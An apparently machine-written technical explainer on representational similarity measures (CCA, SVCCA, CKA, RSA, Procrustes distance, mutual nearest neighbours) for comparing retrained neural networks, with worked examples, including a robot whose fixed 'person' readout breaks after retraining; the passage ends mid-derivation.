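# Representational Similarity Measures Across Retrained Neural Networks and What They Certify

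## Comparing two trained networks from the inside

Representational similarity measures compare how two neural networks encode the same inputs, such as a set of images or texts. Each measure takes both networks' internal activity on those inputs and returns a single number. Researchers use that number to judge how much changed after a second training run or further training of an existing network. The best-known measures are canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and its variant SVCCA, centered kernel alignment (CKA), and Procrustes distance.

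Changes inside a network matter beyond their effect on its answers because engineers also build things that rely on its internals, such as detectors that monitor one layer or goals that refer to a concept the network encodes. Both depend on the network still encoding the concept after training and on the old way of reading it still working.

### Layers, activations and the representation matrix

A network is a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons, also called units. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for the given input. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the last layer's outputs fit the task.

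To compare two networks, researchers run the same inputs through both and record the activations at one layer of each. This gives a matrix for each network, with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a layer's representation as this matrix. With 10,000 photographs and a layer of 512 neurons, it has 10,000 rows and 512 columns. Each row represents one photograph as a point in 512-dimensional space, and each column lists one neuron's activations across all the photographs. *SVCCA*, by Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), treats a neuron as its column of activations, since a table of its responses to every possible input would be infinite.

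The matrix therefore describes the network only on the chosen inputs. A different set of photographs gives a different matrix for the same network.

### Why neuron 17 has no counterpart

If two neurons in a layer of 512 swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, every output of the network stays the same because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that any trained network has many equivalents of this kind. For 512 neurons, the number of possible orderings has more than a thousand digits. Nothing in training favours one of them, so chance settles which neuron ends up with which job, and there is no particular reason for neuron 17 to do the same job in two training runs.

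If two networks differed only in the order of their neurons, pairing the neurons up would remove the difference. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one way to do this. Each hidden neuron gets a signature made of its incoming and outgoing weights, and an algorithm looks for the pairing with the smallest total squared difference between signatures. But many neurons have no good match. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers with the same design and training photographs but different random starts, and all four reached accuracies between 58.65 and 58.84 percent. For each neuron in one network, they then looked for the most strongly correlated neuron in the same layer of another. In the first layer, 17 percent of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5, a low threshold because a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of a neuron's variation. The share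 without a match rose to 37, 63 and 92 percent over the next three layers, then fell to 75 percent in the fifth.

Few neurons also match across separately trained language models. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) describes a 2024 search through five independently trained copies of GPT-2, in which only 1 to 5 percent of neurons met the threshold for counting as universal. Toy models that have to pack 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons show part of the reason, which is that a neuron can carry several features at once. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compared pairs of such models that differed only in their random start. The models in each pair spread their shared features over the neurons in different ways, and almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other model correlated above 0.5.

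What independently trained networks do share, Li and colleagues concluded, is subspaces. One network might spend six neurons on the range of human faces and another five, with no neuron in the first matching any single neuron in the second, although the two groups cover the same ground. The algebra allows this. Call the activations *X* and the next layer's weights *W*, so that the next layer receives the product *XW*. Now mix the neurons with any invertible matrix *A*, and correct the weights with its inverse:

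(*XA*)(*A*⁻¹*W*) = *XW*

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if a layer's activations are mixed linearly and the next layer's weights undo the mixing, the next layer receives exactly what it received before. A rotation is the mildest such mixing because it preserves the distance between the activations for any two inputs. In most networks, reordering the neurons can leave the network's output exactly unchanged, but rotation can do so only approximately. This is because ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero, acts on each neuron separately and gives different results once the axes have turned.

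Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, show the effect in two dimensions, where it can be plotted. They trained the same network several times from scratch to compress images of handwritten digits through a layer of two neurons. The distances between the encoded images were approximately the same in every run, but their coordinates differed.

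For larger networks, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, measured the average gap between matching points in two independently trained networks, as a fraction of the diameter of the whole cloud of points. For a pair of ResNet-18 image classifiers, the gap was 0.382 after the best reordering of neurons, 0.206 after the best rotation (with rescaling), and 0.175 after the best linear map. For two small Pythia language models, the figures were 0.219, 0.150 and 0.131. In both cases, rotation left a gap nearly as small as the best linear map did, while reordering alone left a much larger one. Some gap remained even after the best linear map, so the two runs differ in more than their choice of axes.

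### Retraining and fine-tuning

All of these comparisons concern retraining, which means training a network again from a new random start or on new data. Fine-tuning continues training an existing network, so it starts from the old weights and therefore the old axes. Unless the further training is drastic, there is a fair chance that a given neuron still does roughly what it did before.

A film recommendation experiment shows how much a retrained model's starting point matters. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, trained a model on six months of user ratings to represent each film as a short list of numbers, called an embedding. They then moved the six-month window forward one month at a time and retrained the model. Although neighbouring windows overlap by five months, embeddings trained from scratch were useless for finding similar films among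 the old ones. The researchers also tried a warm start, in which the new model begins from the old embeddings and trains for a third as long. Classifiers fitted on the old embeddings to predict a film's genre then kept working on the new ones, and even did better than fresh classifiers fitted on embeddings trained from scratch.

### A robot that keeps away from people

A readout is a fixed rule that turns a representation into a score for a concept. For example, a warehouse robot with instructions to keep away from people might have a camera and an image network. Its engineers find a weighted sum of the activations in one layer that is high when a person is in the picture, and they fix the weights. The robot backs off whenever this "person" score is above zero.

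Later the engineers retrain the image network from a new random start, with more photographs, and leave the readout unchanged. The new network classifies images as well as the old one did.

In a two-neuron example, the readout subtracts the second activation from the first, and retraining only swaps the two neurons.

| Image | Old activations | Old score | New activations | Score from the unchanged readout |
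|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person nearby | 4, 1 | 3 | 1, 4 | −3 |
| Person far off | 3, 1 | 2 | 1, 3 | −2 |
| Empty aisle | 1, 2 | −1 | 2, 1 | 1 |
| Coat stand | 2, 4 | −2 | 4, 2 | 2 |

The robot now retreats from coat stands and drives towards people. Yet nearly all similarity measures would give this pair of networks a perfect score, because they ignore the order of neurons and the distance between any two images is the same in both networks. The score is correct in a sense, since no information has been lost, but the robot's behaviour depends on the order of the neurons.

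### Three questions in one

Does "person" still mean the same after the retraining? That question bundles together three others:

- Is the information about people still in the representation?
- Does the old readout, left unchanged, still extract it?
- Does it still pick out the same things on inputs that nobody compared?

The answers can come apart, and the later sections test the similarity measures against all three.

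To find out whether the information is in the representation, researchers usually fit a probe, which is a readout trained afterwards on labelled examples to extract the concept. Kornblith and colleagues fitted one classifier to each layer of several image networks and found that in a very deep one, accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through its layers. For the robot, the engineers would collect photographs with and without people and fit new weights to the new activations. In the two-neuron version, they would succeed at once by subtracting the first activation from the second. But the robot still runs the old weights, and a successful probe is no evidence that those work on the new activations.

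Companies that retrain recommendation models run into this regularly. Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025), of Netflix, write in *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* that the embedding space is "completely incompatible" from one training run to the next. They compared each user's embeddings from two models trained two weeks apart, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.013. It rose to 0.82 after a linear transformation that aligns the two spaces and leaves every predicted score unchanged. Both models therefore held most of the same information about users, but in different coordinates, so a readout built for the old model could not use the new embeddings directly. The remaining gap from 1 is harder to interpret because viewers' habits may also have changed during the two weeks.

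The results for the genre classifiers were similar. Maystre and colleagues could apply the old classifiers to embeddings trained from scratch after rotating the new embedding space onto the old one, and a rotation worked better than an unrestricted linear map.

Labelled photographs, a probe's accuracy and a similarity score all concern only the inputs that somebody collected. Suppose the engineers repair the robot's readout and it agrees with the old one on every photograph they have, but all the photographs show people upright and in daylight. Neither matrix has a row for someone lying on the floor under a tarpaulin. Klabunde and colleagues warn more generally that two networks' outputs may agree on a test set because its inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify the differences between the networks.

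### Variance and principal components

The variance of a neuron measures how widely its activations spread around their average over the chosen inputs. Any direction in the space, meaning any weighted sum of neurons, also has a variance. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among the directions uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In trained networks, a few components usually account for most of the variance.

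Independently trained networks are also most clearly alike in these large components. Kornblith and colleagues plotted small photographs on the first two components of one network, colouring each point by the photograph's position on the first two components of another network trained from a different initialization. The colours formed a similar pattern in both. Raghu and colleagues found that 25 well-chosen directions in a layer of 512 neurons preserved nearly all of the network's accuracy. They regard many of the low-variance directions as mainly noise, and their method drops these directions before making any comparison.

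That is a sensible assumption for a network's overall accuracy, but a riskier one for the robot. If few of the photographs contain people, the direction that separates people from everything else may carry little variance, even if much depends on it.

### How the comparisons began

Researchers have compared networks by the similarities among their activations since at least Laakso and Cottrell in 2000, but work on modern deep networks starts with Li and colleagues. Networks trained from different random starts reach nearly the same accuracy, and Li and colleagues wanted to know whether they use the same features to do so. They also had practical reasons to ask. For example, averaging the weights of networks trained in parallel does not work well, but it might if their neurons could be matched first. One-to-one matching failed for many neurons, so they tried to predict each neuron in one network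 from a few neurons in the other. This took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, but it worked poorly in deeper layers, for reasons the researchers said they did not fully understand.

Raghu and colleagues compared whole subspaces rather than single neurons. They trained two small networks on the same simple curves from different initializations. The two networks' most active neurons looked nothing alike, but their best-matched directions were almost identical apart from sign. The method was fast enough to compare every layer with its own final state throughout training, and they found that layers near the input settle first.

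Kornblith and colleagues then tested similarity measures by training ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different starting weights and asking, for each layer of one copy, which layer of another copy was most similar. The correct answer is the layer in the same position. The best version of SVCCA found it 15.1 percent of the time, linear regression 45.4 percent, and their own proposal, CKA, 99.3 percent. The gap was much narrower on Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, where every measure did reasonably well. The test shows only whether a measure can match corresponding layers, and it involves no concept or readout. The researchers called the wider problem ill-defined because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a measure should capture. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists 36 candidate measures.

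## How the similarity measures are computed

All the measures start from two representation matrices, *X* for a layer in the old network and *Y* for a layer in the new one. The layers may differ in width. Most measures first center each column by subtracting the neuron's average activation from it. If all of a neuron's activations are ten units higher in the new network, centering removes the difference.

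The measures must also handle the fact that neuron 17 in one network has no counterpart in the other. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, distinguish two approaches. Some measures, such as CCA and Procrustes distance, search for a transformation that aligns the neurons of one layer with those of the other. Others, such as CKA, tabulate how similar each pair of inputs is within each network and then compare the two tables, which avoids matching neurons. The measures are more closely related mathematically than this division suggests.

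### A worked example

Suppose four photographs differ only in their lighting and in whether they show a person. The old layer has one neuron for the lighting and one for the presence of a person. In the new layer, the lighting neuron's activations have doubled and nothing else has changed.

| Photograph | Old layer *X* (lighting, person) | New layer *Y* (lighting, person) |
|---|---|---|
| A: day, person | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
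| B: day, nobody | 1, −1 | 2, −1 |
| C: night, person | −1, 1 | −2, 1 |
| D: night, nobody | −1, −1 | −2, −1 |

Every column already averages zero, and the two neurons in each layer are uncorrelated. Both neurons have variance 1 in the old layer, while the lighting neuron has variance 4 in the new layer. On a plot, the four old points form a square, and the four new points form a rectangle twice as wide as it is high.

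Stretching the layer preserves its information but leaves photographs that differ in lighting further apart than photographs that differ in whether they show a person. Whether this counts as a change depends on what one cares about, and the measures give different scores because they treat the stretch differently.

### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the old layer's neurons and a weighted sum of the new layer's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then looks for the next best pair, on the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer, and carries on until the narrower layer has no directions left. If that layer has *p* neurons, the result is *p* correlations between 0 and 1, and the usual score is their average:

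mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / *p*

Some researchers average the squares instead.

Canonical correlations can be computed directly, without a search. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) give the standard calculation in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. It first whitens each layer, transforming the activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1. It then finds the singular values of the matrix of correlations between the two whitened layers, which are the canonical correlations. (Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation, and the singular values are the stretch factors.)

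Whitening removes every difference in scale between directions, so invertible linear mixing of the neurons doesn't change the CCA score. In the example, whitening turns the rectangle back into a square, and both canonical correlations and the score are 1. The score would still be 1 if the lighting activations had grown a thousandfold.

Raghu and colleagues wanted this invariance because a later layer can undo any such mixing, but they also gave an example of what plain CCA misses. Suppose layer A has 50 directions, and layers B and C each have 200, 50 of which match A's perfectly. The other 150 are noise in B and useful information in C. CCA gives A and B the same score as A and C, even though A captures everything useful in B but only a quarter of what is useful in C.

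### SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA

To remove the noise, SVCCA splits each layer into principal components and keeps the largest ones until they account for 99 percent of the variance. It then runs CCA on the components it kept. This gives as many canonical correlations as there are components in the layer that kept fewer, and the score is their average.

The cut can remove a whole concept from the comparison. Suppose the lighting activations in the new layer had grown tenfold, so that their variance was 100 and the person neuron's was 1. Lighting would then account for 100/101 of the variance, just over 99 percent, so SVCCA would drop the person neuron from the new layer. The remaining direction correlates perfectly with lighting in the old layer, so the score would be 1 even though the comparison left out how the new network encodes people.

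Two SVCCA scores are comparable only if the researchers made the same cut, and papers define the cut differently. Raghu and colleagues describe it as keeping 99 percent of the variance, but the formula in their appendix adds up the singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. By that formula, lighting has only 10/11 of the total, which is less than 99 percent, so the person neuron stays in. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, instead keep the top ten components of each layer.

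Rotating or uniformly rescaling a layer's activations does not change SVCCA scores, but other linear mixing leaves them unchanged only if SVCCA keeps the same directions. Raghu and colleagues saw this with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron separately. Plain CCA would score the layers before and after this step as identical, but the SVCCA scores were slightly lower because the rescaling changed which directions accounted for 99 percent of the variance.

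Morcos and colleagues preferred to keep all the correlations and weight them. They had compared a layer at many points during training with its own final state, and many of the canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The directions that settled early, on the other hand, stayed settled. They concluded that the unsettled directions were probably noise and should count for less. Their projection-weighted CCA is

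Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨*hᵢ*, *xⱼ*⟩|

Here *hᵢ* is the old layer's half of the *i*-th best-correlated pair, *xⱼ* is the column of activations of neuron *j*, and the angle brackets are the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the old layer's activations. In a test on artificial data with known amounts of shared signal and noise, the plain average increasingly underestimated the shared signal as the noise grew. The weighted average stayed fairly accurate, and SVCCA fell in between.

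The weights come from one layer only, so swapping the two networks can change the score. They also depend on the direction of the axes. When a direction of length 1 lies along a single neuron, that neuron contributes 1 to its weight and the others contribute nothing. After a 45-degree rotation, two neurons contribute 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. Squaring the dot products would avoid this, since 0.71² + 0.71² is about 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the correlations as well gives exactly the share of the variance in *X* that a linear regression on *Y* can explain. That share is a common similarity measure, and it is also asymmetric, because predicting the old layer from the new one is a different task from the reverse.

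### Why ignoring every linear mixing fails for wide layers

Kornblith and colleagues used little more than dimension counting to prove that a measure that is invariant to every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between layers at least as wide as the number of inputs.

Suppose a layer of 512 neurons processes 400 photographs, so that each photograph is a point in 512-dimensional space. Unless the activations are redundant, the 400 points are linearly independent, meaning that no point is a weighted sum of the others. A linear map can send linearly independent points to any chosen targets. In a plane, for instance, a linear map can take two arrows that do not lie on one line to any other two arrows. Some linear map therefore sends the 400 points exactly to the points that the same photographs occupy in a second network. If those target points are also linearly independent,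 pairing the 112 unused dimensions on each side makes the map invertible.

This map turns *X* into *Y* exactly. A measure that ignores all such maps must therefore give *X* and *Y* the same score against any third representation. Let the third representation be *X* itself, and it follows that *Y* is as similar to *X* as *X* is to itself. The argument never uses what the second network has learned, so it could just as well have random weights. (Centering uses up one dimension, so strictly speaking the problem starts one neuron earlier.)

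Layers with more neurons than training examples are common. A convolutional layer with 96 channels on 32 by 32 pixel images has 98,304 neurons, while CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Using more inputs would help, but Kornblith and colleagues found it unnatural that a measure could need more examples than the network was trained on.

They also had an objection to discarding scale that applies to narrow layers. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is sensitive to scale. In the simplest linear networks, it learns along the high-variance directions of the input first, and where it ends up can depend on how large the inputs are. Rotating the inputs makes no difference to such training, but stretching them does. Scale also separates the large principal components, which retrained networks tend to share, from the small ones.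 A measure that discards scale gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their largest components as to two that agree only in their smallest. They concluded that a measure should ignore rotations and uniform rescaling but not unequal stretching.

That argument concerns how training works and does not settle which measure suits a particular readout. But an invariance even broader than CCA's would certainly be too broad. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, stays the same under any invertible transformation, including nonlinear ones. In a network whose layers are all invertible, every pair of layers would therefore have the same mutual information.

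### Centered kernel alignment

CKA compares tables of similarities between inputs. The kernel matrix of a layer has one row and one column for each input, and in the linear version, each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activations. In matrix notation it is *XXᵀ*, where the superscript swaps rows and columns. The kernel matrices of the worked example look like this, with the old entry before the slash and the new one after it:

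| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 / 5 | 0 / 3 | 0 / −3 | −2 / −5 |
| **B** | 0 / 3 | 2 / 5 | −2 / −5 | 0 / −3 |
| **C** | 0 / −3 | −2 / −5 | 2 / 5 | 0 / 3 |
| **D** | −2 / −5 | 0 / −3 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 5 |

In the old network, A and B had a similarity of 0 because their agreement on lighting cancelled out their disagreement on people. In the new network, lighting counts for more, so their similarity rises to 3.

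CKA multiplies each entry of the old kernel matrix by the entry in the same cell of the new one and adds up the products, which gives 80. It then divides this sum by the product of their sizes, where the size of a matrix, written ‖ ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sizes here are √32 and √272, and their product is about 93.3, so CKA is 80/93.3, or about 0.86. This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is treated as a list of numbers.

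The sum of products is, up to a constant factor, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians use to test whether two sets of variables are related. Dividing by the sizes makes the score independent of overall scale. Rotations don't change CKA either, because they leave all dot products unchanged. When there are fewer inputs than neurons, the plain sum is biased, and Klabunde and colleagues point to a corrected version.

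The same number also comes from comparing neurons. For centered columns,

CKA = ‖*YᵀX*‖² / (‖*XᵀX*‖ · ‖*YᵀY*‖)

The top line sums the squared dot products between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other, so the neurons don't need to be matched. Which form is quicker to compute depends on whether there are more inputs or more neurons.

Kornblith and colleagues brought CKA to the comparison of neural networks, but the formula is older. They note that its linear form is the same as both a congruence coefficient from 1951 and the RV coefficient, which statisticians proposed in 1976. The most common alternative to the linear kernel, the RBF kernel, replaces the dot product with exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between two inputs and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A small σ emphasizes close pairs. In most of their experiments, the RBF kernel gave much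 the same results as the linear one.

### CKA as CCA weighted by variance

The difference between CCA and CKA is easiest to see in terms of principal components. For each component of the old layer, list the inputs' positions along it and scale the list to length 1. Call these lists *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, and call the variances that go with them λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Let *v* and μ stand for the same things in the new layer. Kornblith and colleagues show that the two measures then become

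CCA (average of squares) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ⟨*uᵢ*, *vⱼ*⟩² / *p*

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨*uᵢ*, *vⱼ*⟩² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

CCA and CKA both add up the same overlaps between components, but CCA counts them all equally, while CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two components involved.

In the worked example, the lighting components of the two networks overlap perfectly, as do the person components, and all other overlaps are zero. CCA is therefore (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. For CKA, the old variances are 1 and 1 and the new ones are 4 and 1, so the sum is 1 · 4 + 1 · 1 = 5. Dividing by √(2 · 17) gives 0.86 again.

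A term's weight in the sum falls steeply as the spread along its direction shrinks. If both networks encode a concept along a direction with a tenth of the main direction's spread, its variance is a hundredth of the main direction's in each network, and its term gets a ten-thousandth of the weight. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image networks component by component and found that the kernel matrices were similar only in their largest components. In the last layer before the output, the shared part had roughly ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes in the data.

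### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists had been comparing tables of this kind, under the name representational similarity analysis (RSA), for years before CKA became popular. They usually tabulate how far apart the inputs are rather than how similar they are, and then correlate the two tables. RSA has many versions. Klabunde and colleagues describe the original 2008 version, which uses correlations between activation patterns to fill the tables and a rank correlation to compare them.

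Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that one popular version is nearly the same thing as linear CKA. It fills the tables with squared distances and compares them by their cosine. If *K* is the kernel matrix, the squared distance between inputs *i* and *j* is

*Dᵢⱼ* = *Kᵢᵢ* + *Kⱼⱼ* − 2*Kᵢⱼ*

Centering the distance table removes the average of each row and each column. The term *Kᵢᵢ* is constant along row *i* and *Kⱼⱼ* is constant down column *j*, so both disappear, leaving −2 times the centered kernel matrix. The factor −2 appears in both networks' tables and cancels in the cosine, so the result is exactly CKA.

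Ordinary RSA skips the centering, which raises the score. In the worked example, the old squared distances are 4 along the sides of the square and 8 across the diagonals, while the new ones are 4, 16 and 20. The cosine between the two tables is 0.94 before centering and 0.86 (the CKA value) after it. Williams gives a more extreme case with three inputs in two dimensions, where CKA is 0 and uncentered RSA is about a third, the lowest score possible for three points in a plane. An RSA score of 0.4 may therefore indicate very little similarity.

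The equivalence between CKA and RSA extends to nonlinear kernels. CKA with an RBF kernel matches a form of RSA that preserves small distances and flattens large ones. Williams does not cover versions of RSA that use rank correlations, which are hard to analyse, so results about CKA do not automatically apply to them.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance is the most literal of the measures. Rotate one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measure what mismatch is left:

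Procrustes distance = the smallest value of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖ over all rotations *Q*

Rotations here include mirror images, because swapping two neurons is a reflection. No trial and error is needed, since the singular values of *XᵀY* give the answer directly. If *S* is their sum,

Procrustes distance = √(‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2*S*)

The same calculation also gives the best rotation. A rotation of this kind let Maystre and colleagues reuse their old genre classifiers.

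In the worked example, the best rotation leaves the rectangle where it is. Each of the four points is then off by 1, so the distance is √4 = 2. The formula gives the same distance, because ‖*X*‖² is 8, ‖*Y*‖² is 20 and *S* is 12.

A distance of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the activations are. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) contrasts this distance with an angular version that does not depend on overall scale. The cosine of the angle is *S* / (‖*X*‖ · ‖*Y*‖), which in the example is 12/√160, or about 0.95. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, get a similar effect by scaling both matrices to size 1 and reporting the squared distance, which then lies between 0 and 2. In the literature, "Procrustes distance" may mean any of these.

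Harvey and colleagues extended the method to layers of different widths. Adding columns of zeros to the narrower layer makes a rotation possible, and the formula with *S* gives the same result without the padding. They also proved that Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance, used in quantum information theory, between the two kernel matrices. Procrustes distance therefore depends only on the tables of similarities between inputs, as CKA does. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that Procrustes distance also constrains how much readouts fitted to the two representations differ on average.

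CKA still gives small directions much less weight than Procrustes does. CKA adds up the squares of the singular values of *XᵀY*, while Procrustes adds up the singular values themselves. The concept with a tenth of the main direction's spread in both networks therefore gets a hundredth of the main direction's weight in the Procrustes cosine, a ten-thousandth in CKA, and full weight in CCA. Harvey and colleagues found that CKA and the Procrustes cosine are rather loosely related numerically, and they do not expect the two to be interchangeable in practice.

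*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) adds CCA to the same family. The Procrustes cosine between two whitened layers is their average canonical correlation. Partial whitening gives measures between Procrustes and CCA.

The triangle inequality requires that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Procrustes distance obeys it, but the usual scores from CCA, RSA and CKA do not. Suppose the first version of a network encodes only lighting, the second encodes lighting and people equally strongly, and the third encodes only people. CKA is 0.71 between neighbouring versions and 0 between the first and the third. If 1 − CKA is used as a distance, the two steps add up to 0.58, but the distance from the first version to the third is 1. So if someone retrains a model every month and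 compares each version only with the one before, the model's distance from the original can exceed the sum of the monthly distances, even when every monthly score is fairly high. For CCA, converting the average canonical correlation into an angle gives a distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

The last measure compares which inputs are closest to each other, ignoring the exact distances between them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) uses it to compare vision models with language models. The calculation scales each input's activations to length 1 and finds the input's *k* nearest neighbours in each network. The score is the fraction of neighbours that the two networks share, averaged over the inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means every input has the same *k* neighbours in both networks, and 0 means no input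 has any neighbours in common.

Researchers usually set *k* = 10 and use about a thousand inputs. Some divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs across the two lists instead of by *k*. If five of the ten neighbours are shared, this gives 5/15, or about 0.33, instead of 0.5.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives a practical reason for counting shared neighbours instead of using CKA. Early attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend towards alignment. CKA counts every pair of inputs, however unrelated, and it may not matter exactly how similar a network's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. The two measures are the ends of a range, because CKA becomes the neighbour count when its sum includes only pairs that are neighbours in both networks and gives those pairs equal weight.

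In the worked example, the score depends on *k*. With *k* = 2, every photograph has the same two neighbours before and after the stretch, so the score is 1. With *k* = 1, the old network has ties, because A is equally far from B and C. After the stretch, B is closer to A than C is. If we break ties in the old network alphabetically, A and B keep their nearest neighbour but C and D do not, so the score is 0.5.

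*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the measures by how much two networks must share to agree exactly. If all distances match, all lists of neighbours match too, but the reverse is not always true. A nonlinear change that alters every distance but keeps their order leaves all the lists intact, and it can still lower CKA. Two studies using different measures can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of networks without either being mistaken.

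### What each measure ignores

The table shows which changes to a representation leave each score alone, together with the result for the worked example.

| Measure | Rotation | Rescaling all neurons equally | Any invertible linear mixing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored | 1 |
| SVCCA | ignored | ignored | ignored only if the same directions survive the cut | 1 |
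| Projection-weighted CCA | ignored only in *Y* | ignored | ignored only in *Y* | 1 |
| Linear regression, predicting *X* from *Y* | ignored | ignored | ignored only in *Y* | 1 |
| Linear CKA, or centered RSA | ignored | ignored | registered | 0.86 |
| Uncentered RSA with squared distances | ignored | ignored | registered | 0.94 |
| Procrustes cosine | ignored | ignored | registered | 0.95 |
| Procrustes distance | ignored | registered | registered | 2 |
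| Mutual nearest neighbours | ignored | ignored | registered | 1 for *k* = 2 |

None of the measures depends on the order of the neurons. This includes projection-weighted CCA, although Klabunde and colleagues list it as an exception. Each of its weights is a sum with one term per neuron, so reordering the neurons doesn't change it. All the measures except mutual nearest neighbours are also unaffected by adding a constant to a neuron's activations. Mutual nearest neighbours scales each input's activation vector to length 1, which makes the neighbours depend on where zero is.

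Rotating *Y* changes none of the numbers in the last column. After a quarter turn, the CCA score is still 1, CKA is still 0.86 and the Procrustes cosine is still 0.95. But the turn moves the lighting activations to the second neuron, which used to respond to people, so a readout that relies on that neuron to find people now detects daylight. The stretch lowers CKA and the Procrustes cosine but leaves that readout working perfectly.

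### The layer-matching test of 2019

Kornblith and colleagues also tested several versions of CCA on layer matching, which checks whether a layer's most similar counterpart in another network is the one in the same position. They ran the test on ten networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and repeated it on ten Transformers that they had trained to translate English into German, recording activations at four points in each Transformer layer.

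| Measure | Correct layer, image networks (%) | Correct layer, Transformers, lowest to highest of four read-out points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average | 1.4 | 85.3 to 94.9 |
| CCA, average of squares | 10.6 | 87.8 to 95.3 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 87.0 to 96.1 |
| SVCCA, average of squares | 15.1 | 84.7 to 90.8 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 to 83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 to 95.6 |

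The result for image networks did much to establish CKA. With nine layers to choose from, random guessing would have been right about 11 percent of the time, and several versions of CCA did no better. Averaged CCA did far worse, which suggests a systematic error and not just noise. The width theorem offers a likely explanation. The early layers have thousands of neurons, and a very wide layer can match almost anything through a suitable linear mixing, so it may look like the best match for every other layer. Normalization also mattered. HSIC, which is CKA without the division by the sizes of the matrices, found the right layer only 22.2 percent of the time.

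The Transformers fit this explanation. All their layers have the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens, or pieces of text, as inputs. CCA did well under those conditions, and linear CKA scored lower at three of the four read-out points. The exception comes just after a step that multiplies each neuron by its own factor, like the stretch in the worked example. Only this step separates that read-out point from the one before it. CCA is unaffected by such a step, and its average version scored 85.3 percent at both points. Linear CKA rose from 78.6 percent before the step to 95.6 percent after it, so the scale of the neurons evidently carried information about which layer was which.

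The test assumes that layers in the same position do the same job in every training run, and are more alike than layers in different positions. This is plausible for networks with the same design and data, but the test cannot check it. Ding and colleagues started from a similar intuition when they compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random initialization. Under projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layers of two models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA could distinguish the other model's seventh layer from layers 4 and 10 of the first model, and Procrustes distance could separate layers once they were four or five positions apart.

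They then qualified this intuition, because probes fitted to the same layer of different BERT models did not all reach the same accuracy. The random start therefore changes something about what a layer encodes. The effect was small compared with that of depth, but a layer-matching test would penalize a measure for correctly detecting it.

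## How sample size, layer search and input choice distort the scores

Suppose the robot's engineers compare a layer of 512 neurons in the old and new networks on 400 photographs, and linear CKA comes out at 0.56. Two tables of random numbers with 400 rows and 512 columns would score about the same, so this score alone is not evidence of even moderate agreement between the networks.

### Wide layers and few inputs

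The chance score follows from the form of CKA that compares neurons, ‖*YᵀX*‖² / (‖*XᵀX*‖ · ‖*YᵀY*‖). For this calculation, *X* and *Y* each have *n* inputs and *d* neurons, and their entries are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

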